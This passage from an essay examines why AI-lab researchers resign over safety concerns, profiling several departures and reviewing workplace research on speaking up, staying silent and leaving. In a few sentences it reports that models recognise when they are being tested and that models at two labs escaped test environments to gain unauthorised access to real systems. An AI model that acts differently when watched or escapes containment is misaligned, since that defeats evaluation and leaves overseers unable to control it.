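It is unclear whether he had complained to anyone. He wrote with pride about his efforts to build internal transparency mechanisms at Anthropic, so he had evidently tried to improve the company from inside in some way. He also listed defences against AI-assisted biological attacks and research on sycophancy, the tendency of some models to flatter their users. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. He planned to study poetry. The letter led to no visible change at the company.

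Hitzig, an economist, had spent two years at OpenAI working on how the company built and priced its models and on early safety policies. She resigned the week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in a *New York Times* essay. She wrote that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on that information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood.

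Hitzig expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its own rules, but feared that the income would give the company strong reasons to abandon those rules later. OpenAI said it would label the advertisements clearly, keep conversations private from advertisers and not let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig proposed alternatives, including charging businesses more to pay for free access and giving an independent body control over users' data. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Hitzig does not say in the essay whether she had first raised any of her concerns or proposals with her managers.

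### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after only four months there. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from enormous quantities of data, so his job was to make the models more capable, not to research safety. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* traces his career to OpenAI in 2023, where he worked on GPT-4o and other large projects before moving to Anthropic in 2026.

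In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or skip steps in overseeing the models. He thought fear of OpenAI and China sometimes became excessive at Anthropic and helped people there justify pressing ahead.

He had seen for himself that models now recognise when somebody is testing them, and he told Axios that this had become an everyday fact of working with them. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher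 resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies paused some tests. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan.

It is unclear whether Coxon took his objections to a manager or an executive. In an interview carried by The Bhutanese, he said that people at Anthropic openly debated the risks he feared. He said OpenAI was more guarded, partly because leaks to the press made it hard for staff to speak candidly. He probably took part in many such discussions at Anthropic. He objected that the company was racing ahead anyway, and he had not been there long enough to have much influence over that.

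He left voluntarily, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and had prepared his exit carefully. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's account of the affair, his exclusive interview with the *Wall Street Journal* appeared 18 minutes before his posts. Sceptics took this as a sign of a coordinated campaign. paddo replies that anyone leaving with a message would arrange an embargo with a newspaper. That seems right, and an embargo has no bearing on whether the message is true.

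Coxon wrote seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he said of OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused OpenAI's staff of failing to grasp the stakes for civilisation, and Anthropic's of understanding them and racing anyway. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes at length his charge that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. Gizmodo reported his view that stopping a global race might require sacrifices "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

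These posts are a general warning with an unusually blunt verdict on Coxon's employers. They name two companies but identify almost no particular act by either, and Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* corrects some of the louder coverage by noting that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure they work under, but never called it fake. He also argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

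Anthropic had issued no corporate response by the next day. It later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to paddo. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with far more of Coxon's view than he rejected, paddo reports. The day before, Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development of AI. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he describes the speed of progress as a warning sign that the industry needs to slow down.

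paddo compared the essay with Coxon's posts and found that the two men agree about the danger and disagree about the remedy. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on more capable models, while Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Coxon also objected to private companies making the decision, while in Amodei's essay Anthropic sets its own pace and invites outside evaluators to watch. paddo concludes that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh as a verdict after five days, and a chief executive who publicly asks for a slowdown does give staff and governments something to hold the company to. But Amodei had not conceded the point over which Coxon resigned, that Anthropic should stop racing even if its rivals don't.

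It is also hard to tell whether Coxon caused any of this. Amodei's essay came out four days after the posts, but Anthropic's co-founders had backed a public letter on pacing in July, and Amodei could easily have been planning the essay already. Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the warning "scary as hell", and Lichtenberg reports calls in Britain for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but paddo points out that Sanders had started it before Coxon resigned.

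The posts reached far more people than earlier ones. By 13 September the first had 169 million views, against 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in February. Leike had been far more senior, and his charges were more specific, so neither rank nor detail explains the difference. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had turned against AI in the intervening months, mostly because of data centres and electricity bills, and adds that people tend to believe a claim more as they hear it repeated, true or not. Coxon attributed the reach to timing, because the posts came after the summer's escapes. paddo thinks the posts spread because colleagues who still worked at the labs said he was right.

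### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Those colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon, more prominently than anyone had agreed with the people who resigned earlier. Evan Hubinger gave his public estimate of the risk of extinction in a reply to Coxon that began "Jacob is correct here". He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

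Hubinger confirmed Coxon's account of what people at the lab believe and how far they are from a solution. He did not accept that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and "trying its best" sounds like a polite way of saying so. The two positions are closer than they look, since a company can do its best and still be reckless if it carries on when its best is not good enough. Hubinger seems to think that Anthropic's efforts improve the outcome, while Coxon seems to think that they don't justify taking part in the race.

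In a longer statement, Marks also described the state of the technical work, more frankly than companies usually do. He wrote that researchers have methods that nudge AI towards better behaviour but none that reliably align it. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make AI systems that can align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

That plan depends on trusting systems that researchers don't yet know how to align, which helps explain why Marks also wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". He explained that he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research there will make an extinction-level outcome less likely.

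Coxon and Marks therefore agreed about most of the facts, but one resigned and the other stayed. Their different jobs may partly explain why. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the lab has one fewer person making its models more powerful, whereas a safety researcher's departure leaves one fewer trying to make them safe. But Leike and Sharma were also safety researchers and resigned, so the type of job alone doesn't determine who leaves.

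Others joined in more cautiously. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the moment called for extreme caution, and two of OpenAI's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down, according to paddo. None of them seems to have alleged a particular failing by their employer. The risk they ran also looks modest, because Anthropic's chief executive agreed with Coxon on television within the week. Hubinger and Marks could not have been certain of that when they posted, although co-founders of their company had already signed a letter about slowing AI down.

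Critics of the labs explained such warnings as a way to raise the companies' value by making the technology sound powerful. Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, so they could not make the same argument. But it would be an odd way to promote the company to tell the public, shortly before a stock market listing, that it has no plan for controlling what it is building.

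### David Robinson and the nuclear comparison

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned about a month after Coxon and gave his reasons in an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Robinson had seen OpenAI, which had "thrived by trial and error", keep working that way as its systems grew more dangerous. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, so his criticism, unlike Coxon's, referred to a particular event at his own company.

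He blamed the rush from one launch to the next rather than his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. He thought this rush kept the company from being as careful as it needed to be. He argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear power stations, where engineers plan slowly and build in several layers of backup so that a single human mistake cannot lead to disaster. This demand is more practical than those of most departing staff. A lab could adopt much of it without waiting for its rivals, although it would lose time to them.

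Constantin does not mention whether Robinson had proposed any of this inside OpenAI. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The spokesperson added that OpenAI would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. The same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. That looks like the kind of care Robinson was asking for, but publishing the essay can't have prompted the decision, because OpenAI had made it before the essay came out.

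### The ten cases compared

The table's second column covers any concern about the company that the person took to someone with authority there. "Unknown" means there is no good evidence either way.

| Person | Raised inside first? | General warning or specific allegation | By choice or dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Yes | Specific: Google suppressed a research paper | Disputed: she says dismissed, Google says she resigned |
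| William Saunders, OpenAI, 2024 | Unknown | Both: products before safety, and weak oversight of Altman | By choice |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes, and OpenAI confirms it | Specific: poor security | Dismissed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes, by his own account | Mostly general at first, later specific | By choice |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes, by his own account | Specific: safety work lacked priority and computing power | By choice |
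| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes, about Altman's honesty | Neither: he gave no safety reason | By choice |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Unknown | General | By choice |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | Unknown | Specific: advertising in ChatGPT | By choice |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Unknown | General, with a verdict on two companies | By choice |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Unknown | Both: too little care, and a failure in testing | By choice |

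None of the ten departures is a clear case of someone who kept quiet at work and spoke only after leaving. Some of the five in which we don't know what the person said internally may turn out to be. But evidence of what people said in private tends to emerge late, through interviews and lawsuits. In the summer of 2024, for example, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew that Sutskever had written a 52-page memo. Four of the five unknown cases date from 2026, so similar evidence may not have emerged yet.

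By their own accounts, the two people who lost their jobs against their will had both raised specific concerns internally. In each case, the company gave another reason for the departure. Two cases are far too few to show that raising a specific concern puts a person's job at risk, particularly as Leike, Kokotajlo and Sutskever also raised specific concerns and left by choice. Even so, staff at other labs will have read about both cases.

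Company leaders agreed with the employees' concerns more often than they denied them. Altman privately claimed to agree with Kokotajlo and said publicly that Leike was right, and Amodei said much the same about Coxon. Each employee had already concluded, or later concluded, that this agreement would not change what the company did.

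## Why do people keep concerns to themselves at work?

Employees mostly keep concerns to themselves because they expect to suffer for raising them or expect nothing to come of it. Researchers use "psychological safety" for the belief that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated, and "futility" for the belief that speaking up will change nothing. A company can make it safe to speak up and still have employees who are convinced it is pointless, so it matters which belief is keeping them quiet.

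Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary workplaces and ordinary complaints. Morrison's 2023 review covers 158 papers on employees speaking up or staying silent, published in leading journals between 2014 and 2021. Morrison identifies speaking up about ethical problems as the biggest gap in this research, because the standard questionnaires don't ask about reporting misconduct, harassment or fraud. Few researchers have studied employees who feared a catastrophe, and none of the studies described here looked at an AI lab.

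Many of the studies also rely on employees' own accounts of when they spoke up or kept quiet, and there is often no alternative because silence is hard for others to observe. But someone who is fed up at work may give low ratings to the boss, the company and their own openness on the same form, which makes the three look more closely connected than they are. In *Voice Echoes*, a review of what happens after people speak up, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) criticize researchers for often being vague about who rated employees' speaking up and who heard it. Peng (2026) calls research on silence fragmented, with different researchers studying different parts of the problem. The broad patterns are probably sound, since they recur across several methods, but the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to AI labs.

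### What employees hold back

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) is based on interviews with 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, financial services and advertising, all recruited from part-time MBA classes at one university. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise something important with a boss, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

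Interviewees most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35 percent) and pay (27.5 percent). Disagreement with company policies and decisions came up in 22.5 percent of the interviews, and ethics or fairness in 20 percent. Most of those who could speak only about certain things said they could discuss a particular task or project but not the wider organisation. A lab researcher may likewise find it easy to report a bug in a safety test and hard to say that the company should not be building the model.

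The interviewees gave several reasons each, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short service or junior rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
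| Worry about harming somebody else | 20% |
| A distant or unsupportive boss | 20% |

Ten people mentioned futility and nine mentioned punishment, which is too close to tell which is more common. Even among people like these, the true figure for futility could be anywhere from about 14 to 40 percent. The interviewees were also fairly young and were recalling past events, according to the Psych Safety site's summary of *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. They may have been embarrassed to admit keeping quiet, in which case silence is more common than reported.

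In a study by Milliken and colleagues, more employees feared a bad reputation than feared being fired. Milliken and colleagues speculate that once people see a coworker as a troublemaker, they hear innocent questions as attempts to cause trouble, start leaving the person out of discussions, and become slower to help. The person's work then suffers, which seems to confirm the label. Rules against retaliation cover little of this, because it can happen without anyone firing or demoting the person. Lab researchers have a lot to lose from this because they rely heavily on colleagues to review their code and share results.

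High pay and a good education may not make people much more likely to speak up. Some Selected Stories' *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* summarises a 2010 survey of 439 full-time employees by Detert, Burris and Harrison, who found that withholding concerns did not differ by gender, education or income.

### Rules that nobody tests

Some people keep quiet without working out what would happen if they spoke. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They interviewed employees at a large company, then used surveys to find out whether the same beliefs were common elsewhere. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson says that more than 230 people, from every level and region of a multinational high-tech company, described times when they had or had not spoken up. They had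 routinely held back good ideas as well as bad news, which suggests that avoiding offence was not their only reason for staying silent.

Detert and Edmondson developed measures for five of these beliefs, which the blog From the pages, in *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists in shorthand. Spelled out, they are roughly:

- the boss identifies with the way things are done, and will take criticism of it personally;
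- an employee needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem;
- an employee should not go over the boss's head;
- an employee should not embarrass the boss;
- speaking up has bad consequences for the person who does it.

Detert and Edmondson found that people who held these beliefs more strongly were more often silent, even after allowing for personality, attitudes and working conditions. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues explain this by saying that such beliefs work automatically, so an employee may know they hold one but not notice it shaping what they do. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and found that members of the same team tended to share the beliefs. The shared beliefs helped explain why people stayed silent, even after accounting for how open the manager and the organisation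 seemed. The data could not show how the beliefs had developed, but Knoll and colleagues think people bring some of them from home and school and revise them at work, for example after watching how a manager reacts to a challenge in a meeting.

The belief that you need data or a solution before speaking up is a particular problem at an AI lab. Nobody can prove that a model the company hasn't trained yet will escape human control. And if Samuel Marks of Anthropic is right that no method reliably aligns AI, nobody has a full solution to offer. A researcher who waits for proof or a solution may not speak up until the model is in use.

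But these beliefs are sometimes right. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received a formal warning after sending a memo to OpenAI's board. Colleagues who heard about the warning had some reason to think that going over the boss's head was risky.

### Does the boss seem willing to act?

Employees look to their managers for evidence of whether speaking up is safe and whether it will achieve anything. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) cites *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) and other work for the finding that people speak up more to bosses who signal that they will act on what they hear. Responding pleasantly to criticism is therefore only part of being open to it. By Daniel Kokotajlo's account, Sam Altman expressed agreement with him but took little action.

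A boss who seems open can also partly make up for an employee's lack of power. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* summarises a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. They found that people who felt they had little power at work were more likely to withhold important concerns, but much less so if they thought their supervisor was open to input. The experiment helps because a survey alone can't easily show whether powerlessness makes people quiet or quiet people end up with less power.

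Senior leaders, as well as the immediate boss, influence whether employees speak up. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) conducted 89 interviews in four units of a large American high-tech firm, choosing units that had scored high or low on the firm's own survey about speaking up. When employees explained their beliefs about whether to speak, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss. Staff at an AI lab may therefore keep concerns from even a sympathetic team leader if they have heard that a vice-president treats critics badly.

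Some managers discourage criticism because they doubt themselves. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) reports two studies in which managers who doubted they were up to the job tried to minimise the suggestions they received. Newly promoted researchers at a fast-growing lab might well feel that way, though nobody seems to have studied this.

Employees who can't talk to a manager often talk to one another instead. Detert and colleagues studied 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units performed better when employees spoke up more to the leader who could act on what they said, and worse when they spoke up more to co-workers with little power. The talk among co-workers need not have caused the poor performance, since a badly run unit may also give people more to complain about. Open debates like those Jacob Coxon described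 at Anthropic could likewise take place at lunch every day while executives hear very little of them.

### Fear or futility?

How often people speak up at work is only weakly related to how often they withhold something, so encouraging them to speak won't necessarily reduce what they hide. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of 162 papers and found a correlation of −0.15 between the two, on a scale where −1 would mean perfect opposites and 0 no relationship.

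An employee either raises a particular concern or doesn't, but over a year the same person can report ten small problems and hide two dangerous ones. That person would score high on measures of both speaking up and staying silent, while a colleague who notices no problems would score low on both.

Sherf and colleagues also found that voice and silence are linked to different beliefs. Perceived impact is the belief that speaking up will change something, the opposite of futility. The table shows how much each belief helped predict each behaviour.

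| | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voice's predicted variation | 67% | 28% |
| Share of silence's predicted variation | 11% | 85% |

These percentages are shares of the variation that Sherf and colleagues could predict, not of all the differences between people. The 85 percent does not mean that 85 percent of silent employees are afraid.

In a second study, Sherf and colleagues surveyed the same people repeatedly over six months and found the same pattern. People's beliefs predicted their later behaviour, but not the other way round. That makes it less likely that employees keep quiet for some other reason and then decide that their workplace must be unsafe. An experiment that made some employees feel safer but not others would still be stronger evidence.

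If the pattern holds at AI labs, an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation should mainly reduce the number of dangerous secrets, while visible action on past reports should mainly increase the number of people who speak up. Even with both, a new channel may not bring in the concerns a lab most needs to hear. Morrison describes research in which employees with more access to formal channels, such as suggestion boxes, used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might upset the group.

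Other evidence suggests a larger role for futility. Rosen's *Encouraging Voice Over Time* cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Hao and colleagues as suggesting that apathy may be a more common reason for silence than fear. The same meta-analysis, which covered 63,134 employees, also found that psychological safety accounted for a large share of the explained variation in silence. These findings can be consistent with each other and with Sherf and colleagues, because the most common reason for silence need not be the strongest predictor of it. If most employees are mildly resigned and a few are badly frightened, apathy will be the more common reason, but fear will better distinguish those who hide the most.

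*Employee Silence* (Pinder and Harlos, 2001) distinguishes employees who stay silent out of fear, but are still angry and alert to alternatives, from those who have accepted the situation as inevitable. A small outside event can move the frightened group to speak, while the resigned group needs a large, public one. Pinder and Harlos apply this to the wave of assault and harassment allegations in the Canadian military in 1998, when the first published accounts showed other victims that they were not part of some odd minority.

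The public agreement with Coxon looks a little like this, since it followed the summer's escapes and a widely read resignation. But Evan Hubinger and the others who backed Coxon may have been saying the same things inside Anthropic for years, so they are not good examples of people speaking up after keeping quiet.

### A simple rule, with numbers

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent to a calculation of expected costs and benefits. A simple version is that an employee speaks if

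p × B > q × C

where p is the chance that speaking up brings about a change, B is the value of that change to the employee, q is the chance of punishment and C is the cost of the punishment. B and C can be in any unit as long as it is the same one. Punishment here includes a bad name as well as a lost job.

Suppose a researcher at Halden, the invented lab, learns that the company plans to launch its model H3 before the biological-weapons test is finished. The researcher counts a delay as a gain of 100 and the likely punishment as a loss of 30 (both numbers are made up).

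| Situation | p | q | p × B | q × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 | 6 | Silent |
| Risk of punishment halved | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 | 3 | Speaks |
| Chance of change doubled | 0.10 | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | Speaks |
| Almost no chance of change | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 | 6 | Silent |
| Almost no chance of change, risk halved | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | Silent |

In the starting case, the researcher is close to speaking up, so halving the risk of punishment is enough to make them do it. If the chance of change is only 1 percent, the researcher stays silent even when the risk is halved. Halden would have to cut the risk from 20 percent to below about 3.3 percent before this researcher spoke up.

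Protection from retaliation should therefore help some worried employees much more than others. It might persuade an employee to speak up about a broken promise, where p is fairly high, but not about an objection to the lab's whole strategy, where p is close to zero.

When the stakes are very high, the rule gives the strange result that people should speak up even if they will almost certainly fail. If the researcher values preventing a catastrophe at a million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of success is worth 100, far more than the 6 on the other side. Anyone who gave the danger of extinction its full weight would almost always speak up. Employees who believe in that danger and still say nothing must either think their own words would make almost no difference or be deciding some other way. Each explanation probably applies to many people.

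### What the rule leaves out

The most obvious omission is a sense of duty. Some people report a danger because they think they ought to, whatever the odds. Duty could be added to the left-hand side as an amount that doesn't depend on p. In the last row of the table, where the two sides are 1 and 3, a duty worth more than 2 would make the researcher speak. Duty would matter most to employees who have little hope of changing anything, because they have little other reason to speak.

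In Albert Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps people in an organisation long enough to complain. But it can also keep them quiet. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) has a separate category for silence that is meant to help others. A fifth of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed were worried about hurting somebody else. One was reluctant to make a predecessor look bad just before he retired. At a lab, a researcher might keep quiet about a rushed safety test because a friend ran it.

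Fear may also lead employees to overestimate the danger of speaking up because, as Milliken and colleagues point out, frightened people more easily remember frightening things. The q in the rule is the employee's estimate of the chance of punishment, and the real chance could be much lower. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* reports that the more courage people think an act at work requires, the less often it happens. A company that praises its critics for their bravery may therefore remind other employees that criticism is dangerous.

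The rule also leaves out what employees learn from earlier attempts. Rosen reports that people speak up more after a manager accepts an idea and less after a rejection. Rejection can be especially painful for employees who mean to stay, because they care more about the organisation's success. Managers can soften the effect by explaining the rejection considerately, which makes employees feel safer about trying again. In the rule, an unexplained rejection lowers p for the next concern, which may be more serious.

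Staying silent may also harm the employee, which the rule ignores. Sherf and colleagues found that silence was much more closely related to burnout than speaking up was. Silence accounted for 92 percent of the variation in burnout that the two behaviours together predicted. An employee who can't bear to keep quiet and sees no point in speaking up might leave.

### What is different about technical teams?

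In a team of experts, everyone may know about a problem and assume that somebody else has reported it. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) found in *The Voice Bystander Effect* that employees speak up less when they think others have the same information. Such shared knowledge seems to be common. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet about something said that colleagues also knew about it and were uncomfortable raising it.

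The rule can also cover this case. The researcher at Halden starts with a 5 percent chance of changing something, but now thinks a colleague is 60 percent likely to report the unfinished test. If a second report adds nothing, the researcher's own report matters only in the other 40 percent of cases, so p falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. The left side of the rule is then 2, which is less than 3, so the researcher stays silent even with the risk of punishment halved. If every colleague reasons this way, nobody reports the test, and the 60 percent estimate was wrong. This may be a serious problem at AI labs, where hundreds of people can read the same internal results.

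Technical staff may also get less credit for finding problems than for suggesting improvements. Researchers call suggestions promotive voice and warnings about harm prohibitive voice. *The social consequences of voice* (McClean, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared the two in an experiment and a field study with three rounds of data collection. People who proposed improvements gained status among their peers and were more likely to emerge as leaders, but people who pointed out problems saw neither benefit. Among those who proposed improvements, men gained more than women.

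Giving a warning is harder on the speaker than making a suggestion. According to Morrison's review, pointing out problems makes people more anxious, while making suggestions makes them proud. Nieberle and Fladerer add that listeners may become defensive and overlook the good intention behind a warning.

Many people who work on AI safety are paid to find problems, so a tester who reports that a model failed a test is only doing the job. The tester takes a bigger risk by adding that the company should cancel the launch, because that decision belongs to someone else.

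An employee can sometimes turn a warning into a suggestion. The researcher at Halden could propose moving H3's launch from 12 May to 30 May, when the biological-weapons test is due to finish. That is easier to agree to than a complaint that the company is breaking its safety policy, although the request is the same. Coxon's objection to the race between labs would be much harder to rephrase as a suggestion, because he wanted his employer to stop doing what it was set up to do.

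The people around an employee also affect whether they speak up. Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar studied 42 groups of engineers at a large chemical company and found that a group's shared beliefs about speaking up strongly predicted whether its members did so. Two researchers at the same lab with the same worry might therefore behave quite differently because they are on different teams.

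## Why leave first instead of speaking and staying?

Leaving is the only response to a worry that doesn't depend on anyone else. A researcher can be sure that resigning will end their work on the model, but not that complaining to a vice-president will change anything. Someone who can easily find another job, as Jan Leike did, also gives up little by leaving. But employees may do both. In some workplaces they speak up first and leave because nothing happens, and others stop speaking up long before they resign.

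### Does a good job offer make people quieter?

Albert Hirschman thought that easy exit weakens voice (complaining from inside), partly because the members who care most about quality, and would complain the loudest, are often the first to leave. He wrote that people "underestimate the effectiveness of voice" where leaving is the normal response (quoted in *I feel I have no voice*, Creese, Byrne and colleagues, 2021). Loyalty counters this by delaying exit. But Hirschman also thought that a complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave, so having no way out would weaken voice too.

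Rusbult and colleagues found that people with good job options elsewhere were more inclined both to leave and to speak up. They asked 128 psychology students to imagine a job in which the supervisor had started giving arbitrary instructions. Some read that they had an attractive offer elsewhere, and others that they had a poor one. Students with the attractive offer rated their inclination to leave at 5.7 on average on a nine-point scale, against 2.4 for those with the poor one. Their inclination to speak up was also slightly higher, at 6.8 against 6.2. A survey of 473 employees of a large communications company showed the same pattern.

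In a third study, having a good alternative doubled the number of people who asked to transfer and made almost no difference to the number who asked for changes to the job. Eighty students did paid work in a mock newsroom under a supervisor who grew steadily more critical. At the end, each student had to pick one of four memos to send. Of the 40 who could switch to a better-paid task, 16 asked to transfer and 11 asked for changes. Of the 40 whose alternative was poor, 8 asked to transfer and 12 asked for changes.

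An outside offer may give an employee the nerve to complain, since the worst outcome is a move they could accept, but it also gives them a reason not to bother. These studies count against the idea that easy exit always makes people quieter, though the newsroom result suggests that people who can either complain or leave, but not both, tend to leave. Outside options may not matter much to voice anyway. In the survey, job alternatives, job satisfaction and the time and effort people had already put into the job together predicted about a third of the variation in exit, but only about 8 percent of the variation in voice.

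### When speaking up leads to leaving

Whether people leave after speaking up seems to depend on what their manager can do about it. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, studied 136 restaurants at two points in time. They looked at how open each management team was to change, how much managers took part in decisions, and how easily managers could get resources from the wider company. Restaurants where employees spoke up more had higher turnover when any of these was low, but lower turnover when it was high.

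A likely explanation is that employees find out how much influence they have by trying to use it. A sympathetic team leader can rerun a safety test but cannot take the company out of a race with its rivals. A researcher who objects to the race may therefore lose hope of changing it and be closer to resigning than before.

The study compares restaurants, so it can't show that the people who spoke up were the ones who left. Badly run restaurants may also give staff more to complain about and more reason to quit. That could explain why speaking up and turnover rose together under weak managers, but it doesn't easily explain why the relationship reversed under stronger ones.

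Other research also links being able to speak up effectively with staying in a job. *Voice Effects of Public Sector Unions on Turnover*, a study of teachers in New York State, tests Hirschman's model and finds lower turnover in school districts with stronger grievance procedures. In *Voice More and Stay Longer*, Lam, Loi and colleagues (2016) studied two samples of employees in China and found that those with more ethical supervisors spoke up more and were less inclined to leave. They also cite research from 1989 in which employees were less likely to leave if they realised that speaking up could bring change. None of this proves that speaking up keeps people in their jobs, because a good employer may encourage both. The finding that some employees in China were less inclined to leave also doesn't show that fewer of them resigned.

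If the restaurant pattern holds at AI labs, some people who seem to have left instead of raising concerns internally actually left because they had raised them. Leike's account of his departure fits this pattern.

### Going quiet before going

Some employees withdraw well before they leave. *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) studied 499 managers in the restaurant industry and found that those who intended to leave spoke up less. Emotional commitment to the employer did not predict whether people spoke up. Loyalty may therefore delay exit, as Hirschman said, without producing the complaints he hoped the delay would allow.

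Burris and colleagues also found that the intention to leave helped to explain why people speak up less to abusive bosses. An employee with an abusive boss starts to think about leaving, and then sees less point in improving a workplace they won't be in. But among the communications company employees surveyed by Rusbult and colleagues, those more inclined to leave were also slightly more inclined to speak up (a correlation of 0.21). The results may differ because the two studies defined voice differently. Burris and colleagues meant suggestions for improvement aimed at people higher up, while Rusbult and colleagues also included going to a union, and everyone in their survey belonged to one. People who plan to leave may still raise grievances after they have stopped suggesting improvements.

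If lab staff behave like the restaurant managers, a researcher who decides in March to leave in September may raise few concerns during the six months they still work there.

Doctors in Irish hospitals are a clearer example of people who would rather leave than complain. In late 2019, Creese and colleagues asked them whether they would raise concerns about their working conditions. Of the 895 who answered, 227 said they would not, and 181 of those mentioned considering leaving Ireland or giving up medicine. One junior doctor said they would rather leave the job, because they did not think the system had room to change.

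Most of these doctors stayed silent out of resignation rather than fear. Of the 200 who explained their silence in writing, 140 gave reasons that amounted to apathy and 78 gave reasons that amounted to fear, with 18 counted in both groups. One intern compared raising the health service's lack of resources to raising a concern about global warming.

Irish doctors' careers also made silence and exit attractive. Doctors below the top grade of consultant work on six-month contracts, and becoming a consultant takes at least nine years. They move between hospitals so often that one said the conditions were tolerable because nobody stays in a post for more than a year. Irish medicine is also a small field. A doctor pointed out that the consultants who receive complaints also write the references and sit on the interview panels. AI researchers are far better paid and have much more choice, but they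 too work in a small field, where a handful of companies do most of the hiring.

It is hard to tell how much the doctors' silence had to do with their wish to leave. Only a fifth of the doctors who received the survey responded. Creese and colleagues asked only the silent ones to explain themselves, so we can't compare them with doctors who would speak up. Emigration was already common among Irish doctors, and some of the 181 might have been considering it anyway.

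The survey was also about working conditions, and some of the doctors who stayed silent said they would immediately report a danger to a patient, as one already had. A lab employee who discovers a failed safety test is much like a doctor with a patient at risk, and may well report it. An employee who objects to the race between labs is more like a doctor who objects to national staffing levels, which nobody at the hospital can fix.

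### Senior officials who resigned

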